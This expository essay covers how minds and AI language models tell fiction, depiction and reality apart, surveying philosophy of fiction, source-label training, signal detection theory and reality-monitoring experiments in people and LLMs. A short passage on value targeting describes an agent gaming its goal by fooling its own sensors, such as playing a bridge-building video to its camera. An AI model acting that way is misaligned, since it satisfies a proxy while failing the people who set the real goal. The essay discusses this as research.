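# How minds and AI world models tell fiction, depiction and reality apart, and why values depend on it

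## What it means for a system to know that an event is real

Someone may see a house on fire through a window, read about the fire in a newspaper, watch it in a film, or imagine it while lying in bed. In each case the person thinks of a burning house, with smoke and perhaps people running out of the door. Whether the person takes the fire to have happened, or to be happening, in the actual world is a separate question, called the event's *reality status*. People can get this wrong by taking an invented fire for a real one or by dismissing a real one as invented.

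Psychologists have studied such mistakes in memory and perception, and philosophers have long asked what makes a work fiction. The problem now arises for AI systems too. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from a mix of encyclopedias, news, jokes and novels, and people rely on them for facts.

Seeing the fire through the window differs somewhat from the other three ways of meeting it. The philosopher Derek Matravers calls it a "confrontation", because the fire itself causes the perception and the onlooker can run across the road and do something about it. The newspaper and the film offer "representations", whose objects are out of reach whether or not they are real. Mikkonen, reviewing Matravers's 2014 book *Fiction and Narrative*, also reports a stronger claim, that readers understand true and invented narratives in basically the same way. Matravers's example is Thomas de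 Quincey's "The Revolt of the Tartars", a heavily fictionalised account of actual events. Matravers thinks reading it is the same experience whether the reader believes it, disbelieves it or has no idea if it is true. Mikkonen is only partly persuaded, because readers of novels look for closure and accept gaps that they would not accept from a journalist. The distinction between confrontation and representation also has awkward cases, such as the drone operator who kills actual people while looking at a screen. But if Matravers is even roughly right, understanding a story is not enough to tell whether it happened.

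### Three separate questions

In everyday talk, people tend to confuse three questions: whether someone invented the content, whether it is a depiction (a representation in a medium such as print, film or a screen image), and whether the event happened. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

| Case | Invented? | Depiction? | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire outside the window | No | No | Yes |
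| A documentary about that fire | No | Yes | Yes |
| A news report with an honest mistake | No | Yes | Not as reported |
| A forged news report | Yes | Yes | No |
| A novel about a fire | Yes | Yes | No |
| A historical novel that is accurate by luck | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A daydream about a fire | Yes | No | No |

The forged report and the ordinary novel get the same three answers, but the forger presents the content as fact, while the novelist presents it as invented. *Fiction* here means content that its maker presents as invented.

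The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives the example of a famous forgery, "Jimmy's World", which the journalist Janet Cooke wrote for the Washington Post in 1980. The article won her a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned. Philosophers disagree about whether it is fiction. Harry Deutsch defines fiction by the author's act of making things up, so he counts the article as fiction masquerading as fact. Others look at what the author does with the words, and count it as non-fiction because Cooke asserted it. The dispute is mostly about the word "fiction", since neither side thinks the story was true.

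Falsehood does not define fiction either. Nelson Goodman wrote that "literal falsity distinguishes fiction from true report", but by that test a physics textbook with errors would be fiction. Gregory Currie described the opposite case, a historical novel that is still fiction even though the parts its author thought she was making up match exactly what happened.

No feature of a text reliably shows whether it is fiction. Novelists can add footnotes, so these don't prove a text is nonfiction. Free indirect discourse, in which third-person narration gives a character's own view of things, makes fiction more likely but doesn't prove it. Some literary theorists proposed it as a device peculiar to fiction, but Hemingway used it in his early journalism, and it is prominent in Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*. A system that has only the text therefore can't rely on such features to tell fiction from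 nonfiction.

### World models and next-word prediction

A *world model* is the internal representation that a mind or AI system uses to predict what happens, and what would happen if it acted. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers apply it to anything from physics simulators to video generators. In Zhu's formal description, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends on both. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may show only part of it, so the agent must infer the rest.

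The path from state to observation is short for the person at the window, but longer for a newspaper reader, whose observation is a paragraph someone wrote. A reporter who saw a fire and a novelist who imagined one could write the same paragraph. So a good world model for a reader has to cover how texts about fires get written as well as how fires behave.

A system can be good at predicting events without knowing whether they are real. Melanie Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that people also form world models of imaginary worlds, such as those of science fiction and fantasy, and reason well about them. For example, a reader can work out what a dragon will probably do next without believing in dragons.

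*Value targeting* means making a system's goals refer to the intended things in the world and not to representations of them. For example, Taylor et al. (2016) note that tricking one's sensors into perceiving a sandwich in the room is not the same as having one there. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a bridge-building agent that could "succeed" by playing a video of bridge-building to its own camera.

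Language models acquire whatever world model they have mainly by predicting text. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) explains text prediction with the opening of *Moby-Dick*. The simplest language model counts how often "me" follows "Call" and "Ishmael" follows "me" in a collection of writing, then turns the counts into probabilities. A large language model replaces the counts with a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or *weights*, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Zhu argues that this training may teach an implicit model of the world, because texts describe events, actions and their consequences.

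Novels contribute to that model alongside newspapers, since a dropped glass breaks in both. Roland and So cite a count of roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA, about a third of them fiction. *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) puts the number of works of fiction in Books3, one of the collections Meta used, at roughly 60,000. Plain next-word prediction scores "Call me Ishmael" exactly as it would score the first line of a real sailor's memoir.

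So a sentence can be probable without being true. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is very predictable, though Holmes is fictional. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) treats the ability to tell real-world facts from "flights of fancy" as a prerequisite for using language models to answer questions about the world. It also notes earlier doubts about measuring that ability by the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, which are affected by surface features of the wording. Evidence that a model separates the real from the fanciful may therefore have to come from its internal representations.

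A model can hold information in two places. Its weights store what it learned in training, and its *context* is the text it is reading now, such as a question, an attached document or the conversation so far. Reading does not change the weights, so what a model picks up from its context is lost between calls, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, unless someone puts it into the next prompt.

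How well a model can use a fact can depend on whether the fact is in its context or was learned in training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using one-sentence descriptions of made-up celebrities. A typical sentence gave a name, such as Daphne Barrington, and then a description, such as the director of a certain film. The model had to supply the name when given the description. It was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in context, but scored near zero when the researchers instead trained it further on the sentences (*finetuning*). The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge, and adding the model's own written-out inferences to the training data removed most of it.

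"This is only a story" states a fact about a text. A model can read that warning alongside the story when both are in its context, but if it learned them in training, it may later retrieve the story from its weights without the warning.

### A stored label or a later judgement

A person who reads about fires has usually seen one, but a system that learns mostly from media encounters almost every event only as a representation. Even when a language model runs a command on a computer, the result comes back as text. The system therefore has to infer whether an event is real. It can either store a label with the content when it learns it, or judge later from clues in the content and its surroundings. People appear to rely heavily on later judgement, according to the source-monitoring framework in psychology.

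For language models, the obvious label is the source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. The model was trained to predict only the document, not the label. They removed the labels for the last 10% because a model trained with labels throughout did badly without them, scoring 28.8 instead of 42.7 on one science test. With the unlabelled final phase, a model of 1.6 billion parameters matched the average score of a conventional model trained on 50% more text.

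The labels also gave some control over the model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the labelled model scored 60.9 when its prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. But invented addresses worked too. Gao and colleagues concluded from trials with scrambled addresses that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A model can learn that two groups of documents differ without learning that one of them reports real events.

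Later, *MAPLE* (2026) also found a small but consistent benefit from keeping source information while training on news, and it suggests extending labels to the type of source, such as books or web pages. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) is more pessimistic about labels on documents that a model receives in context. The models compared dates without being told to, but they ignored source reliability even when told to use it. The paper suggests this is because predicting news text requires comparing dates, while judging whether a source is reliable "was never a prediction target".

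That explanation probably goes too far. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found that all the models tested could identify which sources were better than others but did not consistently act on this. In one task, a model received one untrustworthy document containing the answer to a question, along with 15 irrelevant documents, and instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources and abstain if unsure. When the untrustworthy document was fan fiction, GPT-4o and o3 repeated its claim 99.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3%. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier. In another task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described fan fiction as "not a factual source", but its factual summary still included a grant programme that existed only in the fan fiction.

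Ahdritz and Kleiman trace the weakness to training on text without source labels, which leaves a model to sort its sources mainly by style. Clues in the context can also have a large effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked how a model internally represents whether statements are factual. That representation shifted strongly in conversations that cast the model in a role, but very little after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. The only other such story tested, about a conscious language model with the tested model's name, shifted it somewhat more. Explicitly framing content as fiction seems to help the model keep it separate from what it represents as fact.

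### Sensitivity and criterion

A single accuracy score hides how a system goes wrong. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research, splits performance into two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d', measures how well an observer separates two classes. *Criterion*, written c, measures how much evidence the observer demands before answering "real". Let a hit be a real event that the observer calls real, and a false alarm an unreal event that the observer calls real. Then, in the form that *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of mental imagery and perception, uses:

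d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. An observer who guesses has equal rates of hits and false alarms, so d' is zero. The value of c is positive when the observer leans towards answering "not real" and negative when the observer leans towards "real".

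| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 20% | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 | −0.22 |
| System B | 60% | 3% | 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13 | 0.81 |

The two systems tell fact from fiction equally well, but System A too readily accepts fiction as fact, while System B rejects 40 of every 100 real events as fiction.

Whether A or B is better depends on how many of the events they judge are real. Given 500 real and 500 unreal events, A makes 150 errors and B makes 215. Given 100 real and 900 unreal events, A makes 190 errors and B makes only 67, and of the 270 events that A calls real, 180 never happened. The theory usually assumes two bell curves of equal width. In that case, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is the natural logarithm of the odds against "real", divided by d'. This is 0 for the even mixture and about 1.03 for the mixture with 900 unreal events. The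 best criterion also changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. A smoke detector should be closer to A, and a court of law closer to B.

The single-document fan-fiction task includes only untrustworthy documents, so it gives a false-alarm rate but no hit rate, and a model that always answered "I don't know" would get a perfect score. When Ahdritz and Kleiman gave the models a fan-fiction document and a conflicting encyclopedia article, o3's error rate fell to 2.8% and GPT-4o's to 24.3%. These numbers are not directly comparable with the single-document results, because choosing between two documents is easier than judging one alone. But they suggest that o3, at least, had plenty of sensitivity and a very low criterion.

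## Remembering whether a word was given or imagined: people and language models

In the early 1970s the psychologists Marcia Johnson and John Bransford tested people's memory for short stories they had heard. In one story the phone rings late at night, and a spy throws a secret document into the fireplace just in time. Listeners often claimed later to have heard that the spy burned the document. Johnson points out in *Reality Monitoring* that there may have been no fire, and the spy may only have wanted to hide the document. The listeners had filled in a likely event while following the story, and then remembered it as something they had heard.

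Johnson wondered what keeps people from filling their memories with inventions. She and Carol Raye began to study *reality monitoring*, the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined, and set out a theory of it in 1981. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended the theory to other questions about where a memory came from, such as whether someone saw an event or only heard about it later.

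### How people judge the source of a memory

According to the source-monitoring framework, people work out where a memory came from by using its contents, because the memory has no label recording its source. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, list the main kinds of evidence: sensory detail such as colour or pitch, context such as place and time, meaning and emotion, and traces of the mental work that produced a thought. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it came from the radio.

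On average, memories of perceived events have more sensory and contextual detail, and memories of imagined events have more traces of mental work. But the two kinds overlap. Johnson and Mitchell point out in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

One of their everyday cases is a person who can't remember whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. Suppose it's a pill they take every morning. They remember a few fragments: the kitchen, a glass of water, a bitter taste, and the thought "I must do that after breakfast". They compare these with what they would expect to remember from taking the pill and from only thinking about it. The taste suggests they took it, since a plan to take a pill seldom comes with a taste. The thought about breakfast suggests a plan. The kitchen is weak evidence either way, because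 they are there every morning and the image could come from another day. If the taste is clear enough, they decide that they took the pill, usually without noticing that they made a judgement.

People differ in how clear a memory must be before they accept it, and they tend to be stricter when a mistake would have serious consequences. They may then reason more slowly and look for other evidence, such as by counting the pills left in the packet. Slow reasoning can also overturn a vivid memory. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day.

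The theory predicts more mistakes when the sources resemble each other. In an earlier experiment that Garrison and colleagues describe, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people more often mistook an imagined object for one they had seen if it resembled something they had seen. The more similar objects they had seen, the more mistakes they made, so memories of real objects can contribute to a false memory of seeing an imagined one.

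### A word-pair experiment with people

Garrison and colleagues tested 45 native English speakers on 288 familiar pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy" and "bacon and eggs". Participants always saw or heard the first word. They then either saw or heard the second word, or got three dots or a silence and had to complete the pair themselves. Next, they said the whole pair aloud or silently. After each block of 24 pairs, a test gave them the first word of each pair, mixed with 12 new words. For each word, they had up to four seconds to say whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or never met the pair.

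Participants recognised pairs they had completed themselves better than pairs that came complete, scoring 89.8% and 82.8% respectively after false alarms were subtracted. When judging where the second word came from, they were worse at identifying imagined words as their own in the blocks with sound than in the blocks with text. This fits the theory, because a word said silently in one's head is more like a spoken word than a printed one. Speaking aloud improved judgements of source. Garrison and colleagues had no firm prediction about this, since participants spoke both kinds of pair.

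Participants more often mistook an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse, whether they had read or heard the pairs and whether they had spoken or only thought them. Psychologists call this an *externalisation bias*. One explanation, known as the "it had to be you" effect, is that people expect to remember the effort of coming up with something, so when they don't, they conclude that it came from outside. Simons, Garrison and Johnson, in *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring*, note that the opposite mistake also happens, as in cryptomnesia, where someone takes another person's idea for their own.

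The experiment may overstate the size of the bias. Garrison and colleagues counted wrong-source answers as a share of all errors, including the error of calling an old pair "new". Participants forgot fewer of the pairs they had completed themselves, so they called fewer of them "new", which alone raises the share of errors that were about source. But other studies have found the bias without using this measure. In those studies, people who wrongly recognised a new word tended to say that it came from an outside source.

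### The same task for language models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard gave a similar task to six models whose weights anyone can download. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and the other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, and Llama 4. The words came from lists that psychologists use to produce false memories. For example, people who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" may later remember hearing "needle".

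In each trial the model received a first word followed by either a second word or a blank. It had to copy the second word or come up with one, and rate how closely the two words were related. It then had to say whether the second word was "external" (supplied in the task) or "internal" (its own), and rate its confidence in that answer from 1 to 6. Ranjan and colleagues arranged these steps in three ways:

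- In the *single-turn* design, the model did everything in one reply, and each pair had a fresh context.
- In the *trial-chain* design, the model did the same steps one at a time, over four turns of a conversation.
- In the *episodic-chain* design, which is closest to the human experiment, the model first went through 10 or 20 pairs. Only then did the test begin, giving the first word of each pair and asking where the second had come from.

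When the source question came immediately, in the single-turn and trial-chain designs, all six models identified their own words perfectly. This is weak evidence of source memory, because the blank was still in the prompt and a model that always answered "internal" would also score perfectly on its own words. Scores on supplied words varied widely. Llama 3.3 scored 94.4% in the single-turn design and 100% in the trial-chain, while the smaller Gemma 3 scored 47.9% in the trial-chain.

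Some of these errors began before the source question, when the models wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one. Ranjan and colleagues call this a *reading hallucination*. The smaller Gemma 3 did this on 63.2% of supplied words in the single-turn design. Suppose the prompt supplies "needle", but the model writes "pin" and then answers "internal". The scoring counts this as a mistake about the source, but the answer is arguably right about the word the model wrote.

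Misreading explains only some of the errors, however. In the trial-chain design, the same model misread only 10.4% of the supplied words, but it identified the source of just 53.5% of the 129 words it copied correctly. When the task took a single turn, it identified the source of all 53 words it copied correctly. Merely splitting the task over several turns made the source much harder for this model to report.

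### After a delay

On the delayed test, the models did better on supplied words than on their own words, reversing the earlier pattern. In some runs they also received feedback after every answer. The table gives average accuracy across all six models.

| | Supplied words | Self-generated words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

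Much of the models' 76% score on words that came from outside reflects a habit of answering "external", since without feedback they also gave that answer for 61.5% of their own words. Ranjan and colleagues separated sensitivity (d') from criterion and found that d' was close to zero for most of the models. One version of the larger Gemma 3 called all its own words "external" in 376 of 400 runs. The exception was Llama 3.3, with a d' of about 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

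Ranjan and colleagues interpret the advantage for supplied words as support for the source-monitoring framework, in which perceived items should carry richer evidence of their source. The near-zero sensitivity makes this hard to accept, because if supplied words left better evidence, the models should have been able to tell them from their own. The lean towards "external" resembles the human bias but may have a simpler cause. The test showed only the first word of each pair, which always came from outside, so a model that confused it with the missing second word would answer "external" every time.

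Related words also affect people and models differently. Related words and objects make false memories more likely in people. The models copied related pairs slightly more accurately in the immediate tests, and relatedness had almost no effect on their judgements of source after the delay. A model would have predicted a related word anyway, which probably makes the word easier to copy.

### Feedback and confidence

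Feedback closed the gap between the two kinds of word but did not make the models more accurate overall (see the last column of the table). It mostly made them answer "internal" more often. Each feedback message stated whether the model's last answer was right and what the correct source had been, but not how the model could have known.

Feedback affected the models very differently, which the averages don't show. With feedback, Llama 3.3 improved to a d' of 2.28 in the shorter runs. The smaller Gemma 3 fell to −0.95, so it tended to call its own words "external" and the supplied words "internal". Ranjan and colleagues describe the model as inverting its answers, not losing the ability to tell the two kinds of words apart. Feedback also raised the odds of reading hallucinations, nearly fourfold in the shorter runs and more in the longer ones.

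A confidence rating is useful only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The models' ratings broadly met this standard when the test came immediately. After the delay, the difference between right and wrong answers averaged 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. Similarly, in the human study that supplied the word pairs, people were as certain about their wrong answers on imagined words as about their right ones.

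The most striking case is again Llama 3.3. With feedback in the shorter runs, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 34% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. So as the model became more accurate, its confidence became misleading. But this figure pools supplied words with the model's own, and its general level of confidence differed between the two. Among supplied words alone, its confidence became a better guide with feedback. Someone who used the ratings to decide which answers to trust would still go wrong unless they already knew the source of each word, which is what the answers were meant to tell them.

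### Why this is not ordinary forgetting

The models took the word-pair test in the same conversation as the pairs, so they were in roughly the position of a person taking it with the whole list, blanks included, open on the desk. That person could check where the partner of "bacon" came from by looking at the list. When people get the source wrong, they have usually lost some of the evidence or stored it poorly, whereas the models apparently failed to use evidence that was still in the conversation.

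The software that ran the models limits how much of a conversation they receive, and Ranjan and colleagues left that limit at its default, so the earliest pairs may have dropped out of the longest runs, particularly when feedback messages added to the length. This probably doesn't explain the main result. Llama 3.3 did best in the shorter runs with feedback, which suggests that the pairs were still available there, and several other models did badly in even shorter conversations without feedback.

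Even with a fact in its context, the model must therefore find the right line and interpret it correctly. To answer Lampinen and colleagues' questions about made-up celebrities, the model only had to report what was in the text, but in the word-pair test it has to infer who wrote a word from whether an earlier prompt had a blank.

We also can't conclude much about models in general from these six, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how many parameters a model uses at a time, not how many it has in total. Llama 4, the largest model they tested, uses only part of its network for each word, and it did no better than much smaller models on several measures. But it was the only model of that type, so the suggestion rests on a single case.

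### Results from stronger models

Researchers have tested stronger models on a related ability, recognising their own text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that a model had not written into its earlier replies, then asked the model whether it had written all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions that went against its usual preferences, and never denied writing text that was its own. With stronger prompting, it detected up to 95% of one kind of insertion.

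So this model leaned the opposite way from the small ones, and treated text as its own unless it had good evidence against it. *Know Thyself?* (2025), by contrast, gave models a text, asked whether they had written it, and found that they leaned towards denying it. Most scored below a baseline of 90%, and they rarely considered themselves as possible authors. The direction of the bias seems to depend on how the text arrives, so it is risky to say that language models have an externalisation bias like the one in people.

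The stronger models also relied on indirect clues. Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own work in long coding sessions but close to chance on ordinary chats, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to claim a coding session if it had succeeded. Their judgments also depended on style and on stray formatting marks that had nothing to do with authorship. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, likewise found that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label. The source-monitoring framework describes something similar in people, except that the conversation does contain labels and the models give them too little weight. A single word has almost no style, which may be part of why the word-pair test is so hard.

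When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation with inserted replies, without asking about the insertions, only Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, ever mentioned them, and only rarely.

A model may still react to its own text without reporting it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain five chat models were about each next word as they read different answers to the same questions. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also missing from a version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant.

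The model seemed to use a different mechanism when asked for an explicit answer. Researchers asked Llama 3.1 to think of a food, and began its answer for it with "Haggis is". The model usually reported that someone else had written the opening. The researchers then replaced its internal record of the question with that of a question about haggis, and the reports stopped, even when the replacement was made after the answer was complete. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with what it had been about to write, but only when asked who wrote the opening. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models check a text against their earlier intentions.

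Like a person in the source-monitoring framework, Llama 3.1 infers the source when it needs to. Its explicit answers made no use of one piece of evidence, the signal that lowered its uncertainty on its own text. The models in the word-pair experiment might have had a similar unused signal, but Ranjan and colleagues looked only at their answers.

### Who produced it and whether it happened

Even a perfect score on the word-pair test would show only that a person or model remembers who produced each word, which is just one part of an event's reality status. The test can't measure whether they know what is true, because no fact about the world makes "eggs" the true partner of "bacon". With real content, source and truth are separate questions. If a user pastes a chapter of a novel into a conversation, its source is "external", though nothing in the chapter happened. A model's own conclusion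 that a train must have arrived late is "internal", but it is also true if the model reasoned correctly from accurate information.

Remembering the source can still prevent serious mistakes. A model that mistakes its own earlier guess for something the user said may treat the guess as confirmed and build on it. But people and models also have to tell external sources apart from one another. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay discussed the absorption of fiction into fact as one such problem, and Johnson and Mitchell give the example of someone who has read about an invasion by space aliens. The reader knows they read the story rather than imagined it, but still has to remember whether it was in a tabloid or a news magazine.

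## Telling a mental image from a faint real picture

People can confuse the imagined with the real during an experience, as well as in memory. In the classic demonstration, from 1910, a psychology student named Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to look at a point on a screen and picture an object there, such as a tomato, a book or a banana. Without telling them, she projected a faint patch of colour in the right shape onto the back of the screen, just bright enough to be visible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*, none of her subjects realised they were seeing anything real, except on a couple of occasions when someone mishandled the projector. The subjects ranged from a ten-year-old child to trained observers from the laboratory.

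The projections affected what people experienced. Some expressed surprise at imagining an upright banana when they had been trying to imagine a horizontal one. People also added details that were not in the projection, such as the veins of a leaf or a readable title on the book. Their experience therefore mixed the projected picture with their own imagery, and they took all of it for imagination.

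People who were not trying to imagine anything saw the patches clearly. When Sydney Segal repeated the experiment in the 1960s, her subjects noticed the patches too, until she had them relax beforehand. Some relaxed subjects then absorbed even a mismatched picture into what they were imagining. When Segal asked them to imagine the New York skyline while she projected a faint tomato, several reported imagining New York at sunset. She concluded that forming an image interferes with seeing, so a real picture has to be stronger for people to detect it. Psychologists now mostly use "the Perky effect" to mean this loss of visual performance rather than the confusion that Perky reported.

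### One critical trial per person

Perky's experiment can surprise each person only once, because people who realise that a real picture might appear start watching for it. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, therefore tested hundreds of people online and gave each a single critical trial.

Participants looked at flickering visual noise and imagined a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) tilted to the left or right. After each trial they rated how vivid their image was from 1 to 5. The first nine trials contained only noise. On the tenth, a faint grating gradually appeared, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. Participants rated their imagery as usual and were then unexpectedly asked whether there had been a grating on the screen or they had only imagined it.

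There are two rival accounts of how people might answer. Let X be the strength of the signal from the screen, V the strength of the mental image, and α the weight given to the screen. People answer "real" if the total, P, exceeds a threshold T.

- *Discounting:* P = αX − V. The brain registers that it meant to imagine a grating and subtracts what it expected to produce.
- *Mixing:* P = αX + V. The brain adds the two signals together and keeps no record of how much came from each.

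Suppose X is 1, V is 2, α is 1 and T is 2.5. If the two gratings match, mixing gives a total of 3 and the answer "real", while discounting gives −1 and the answer "imagined". If the gratings are at right angles, the signals belong to different patterns and don't combine, so under mixing neither signal reaches the threshold. Dijkstra and Fleming also considered a null model in which imagery and perception never interact.

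Mixing also predicts that people who answer "real" should report more vivid imagery, because the picture on the screen and the mental image add to the same total. Under discounting, they should report less vivid imagery.

Mixing fitted the results better. Among the 272 people in the analysis, 41% of those whose mental image matched the grating judged it real, compared with 25% of those whose image didn't match. In the matching group, people who answered "real" rated their imagery 3.12 on average, and those who answered "imagined" rated it 2.16.

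The gap between 41% and 25% is hard to interpret exactly, because Dijkstra and Fleming excluded 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. In the non-matching group, the wrong tilt was the one people had imagined. Someone who mistook a pure mental image for a real grating therefore counted towards the 41% in the matching group but was excluded from the non-matching group. Part of the gap may come from such people rather than from images adding strength to a faint grating. Either way, people were mistaking imagery for perception, which is the opposite of what discounting predicts.

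Participants might also have rated the vividness of the real grating by mistake. To rule this out, Dijkstra and Fleming ran the experiment again with no grating on the critical trial. Of 339 people, 40 still reported one, and they had rated the vividness of their imagery at 2.8 on average, compared with 2.29 for the rest. *Mistaking imagination for reality* tested another possible explanation, expectation, and found in three experiments that imagining a grating made people more inclined to report that same grating whatever they expected to see.

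In the experiment without a grating, the people who were fooled had also reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials, as mixing predicts. The model fits the first experiment less well, because there the people who wrongly dismissed a real, matching grating had also reported more vivid imagery earlier. The simulations used one fixed threshold for everyone, and under that assumption vivid imagery should have made these people more likely to judge the grating real. Perhaps people with vivid imagery learn to set a higher threshold for accepting something as real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to find a threshold that cleanly separates imagined from real.

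A movable threshold might also explain why Perky found the opposite. Few people in 1910 would have suspected a hidden projector, so her subjects had little reason to think the images came from outside their own minds. Dijkstra and Fleming say her result could also have been a fluke of a small sample, or her subjects' experience could have felt real even though they reasoned that it wasn't. One subject said, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real".

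### Whether imagery helps or hurts detection

Reeves (2026), in *Imagery*, disputes the Dijkstra group's view that imagery makes real stimuli more visible. Reeves reanalysed one of the group's earlier experiments, in which people reported whether a grating was present in noise. The table shows the results for a medium-contrast grating, with c calculated from the same rates.

| | False alarms | Hits | d' | c |
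|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imagery | 4.2% | 55.5% | 1.87 | 0.79 |
| Imagining the same grating | 8.0% | 62.2% | 1.72 | 0.55 |

With imagery, people reported more of the gratings that were there, but also nearly twice as many that weren't. Their sensitivity fell slightly. Reeves found lower sensitivity with imagery in five of six comparisons, across three contrasts and both kinds of image.

These numbers are compatible with mixing. If imagery adds the same amount of signal whether or not a grating is present, hits and false alarms both rise and d' stays about the same. But a person who only lowered their standard for answering "real" would produce the same pattern, and yes-or-no answers can't separate the two explanations. The vividness ratings are therefore important to Dijkstra and Fleming's case, since a lower standard would not by itself make an image more vivid.

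Reeves proposes that imagery strengthens the signal from a matching stimulus but also adds noise, which grows with the signal:

d' = αS / √(1 + β²S²)

Here S is the strength of the stimulus, α is now the boost from imagery, and β is the amount of extra noise. Imagery helps when the stimulus is weak enough for the boost to outweigh the noise, and hurts when the stimulus is stronger than that. When 54 students had to say where a briefly shown line had appeared, imagery helped those whose d' without imagery was below about 0.7 and hurt those above it. Some of this crossover is probably regression to the mean, because Reeves sorted people by their scores without imagery, and those who had scored low by bad luck would have tended to do better with imagery even if it had no effect. The model has other support, though, including experiments in other laboratories where imagery helped people detect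 very faint targets.

Reeves also gives a more mundane reason why the Perky effect has shrunk over the decades. Segal's subjects got about 90% of trials right without imagery, while many later experiments aimed for about 71% or lower, a level at which imagery impairs performance less.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Reeves is mainly interested in how well people detect a stimulus, while Dijkstra and Fleming are mainly interested in whether people think an experience came from outside the mind. Imagining a tomato could make someone worse at detecting a faint real one and also more likely to say one is there. Reeves accepts that people judge reality by the strength of an experience, but counts its plausibility and how little control they have over it as part of that strength.

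### Brain activity and the threshold

In 2025 Dijkstra's group published a brain-scanning version of the task in the journal *Neuron*. Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain* reports that 26 people looked for diagonal lines in noise while imagining lines that ran either the same way or at right angles. Real lines were present half the time. Participants again reported lines more often when they were imagining the same ones they were looking for, even when none were there.

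Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region that helps people recognise objects and faces, predicted these mistakes. The region was active during both seeing and imagining, and the stronger its activity, the more likely people were to call the lines real. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, the researchers think this activity, which they call a "reality signal", is the sum of the signals from perception and imagery. Activity in the anterior insula, a region deeper in the brain, rose along with it. The researchers propose that this region compares the signal with a threshold to produce a yes-or-no decision.

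Frontal regions may also take part. In scans of 35 people, Dijkstra and Fleming had already found that activity in the anterior insula and two frontal regions tracked both how vivid people's mental images were and how clearly they saw real pictures. The two patterns of activity were only slightly similar. A classifier trained to tell vivid from faint in one task was 52% to 53% accurate in the other, where guessing would give 50%.

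In *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, a commentary on the *Neuron* study, Nakamura and Lau (2025) describe higher brain regions as monitoring the fusiform signals. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because two regions can become active together without one monitoring the other. Scientific American reports that Dijkstra hopes to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to see whether that makes things seem more or less real. She told Live Science that the lines were very simple compared with what people see in ordinary life. Someone who vividly imagines a pink elephant presumably won't believe it is real, however strong the signal.

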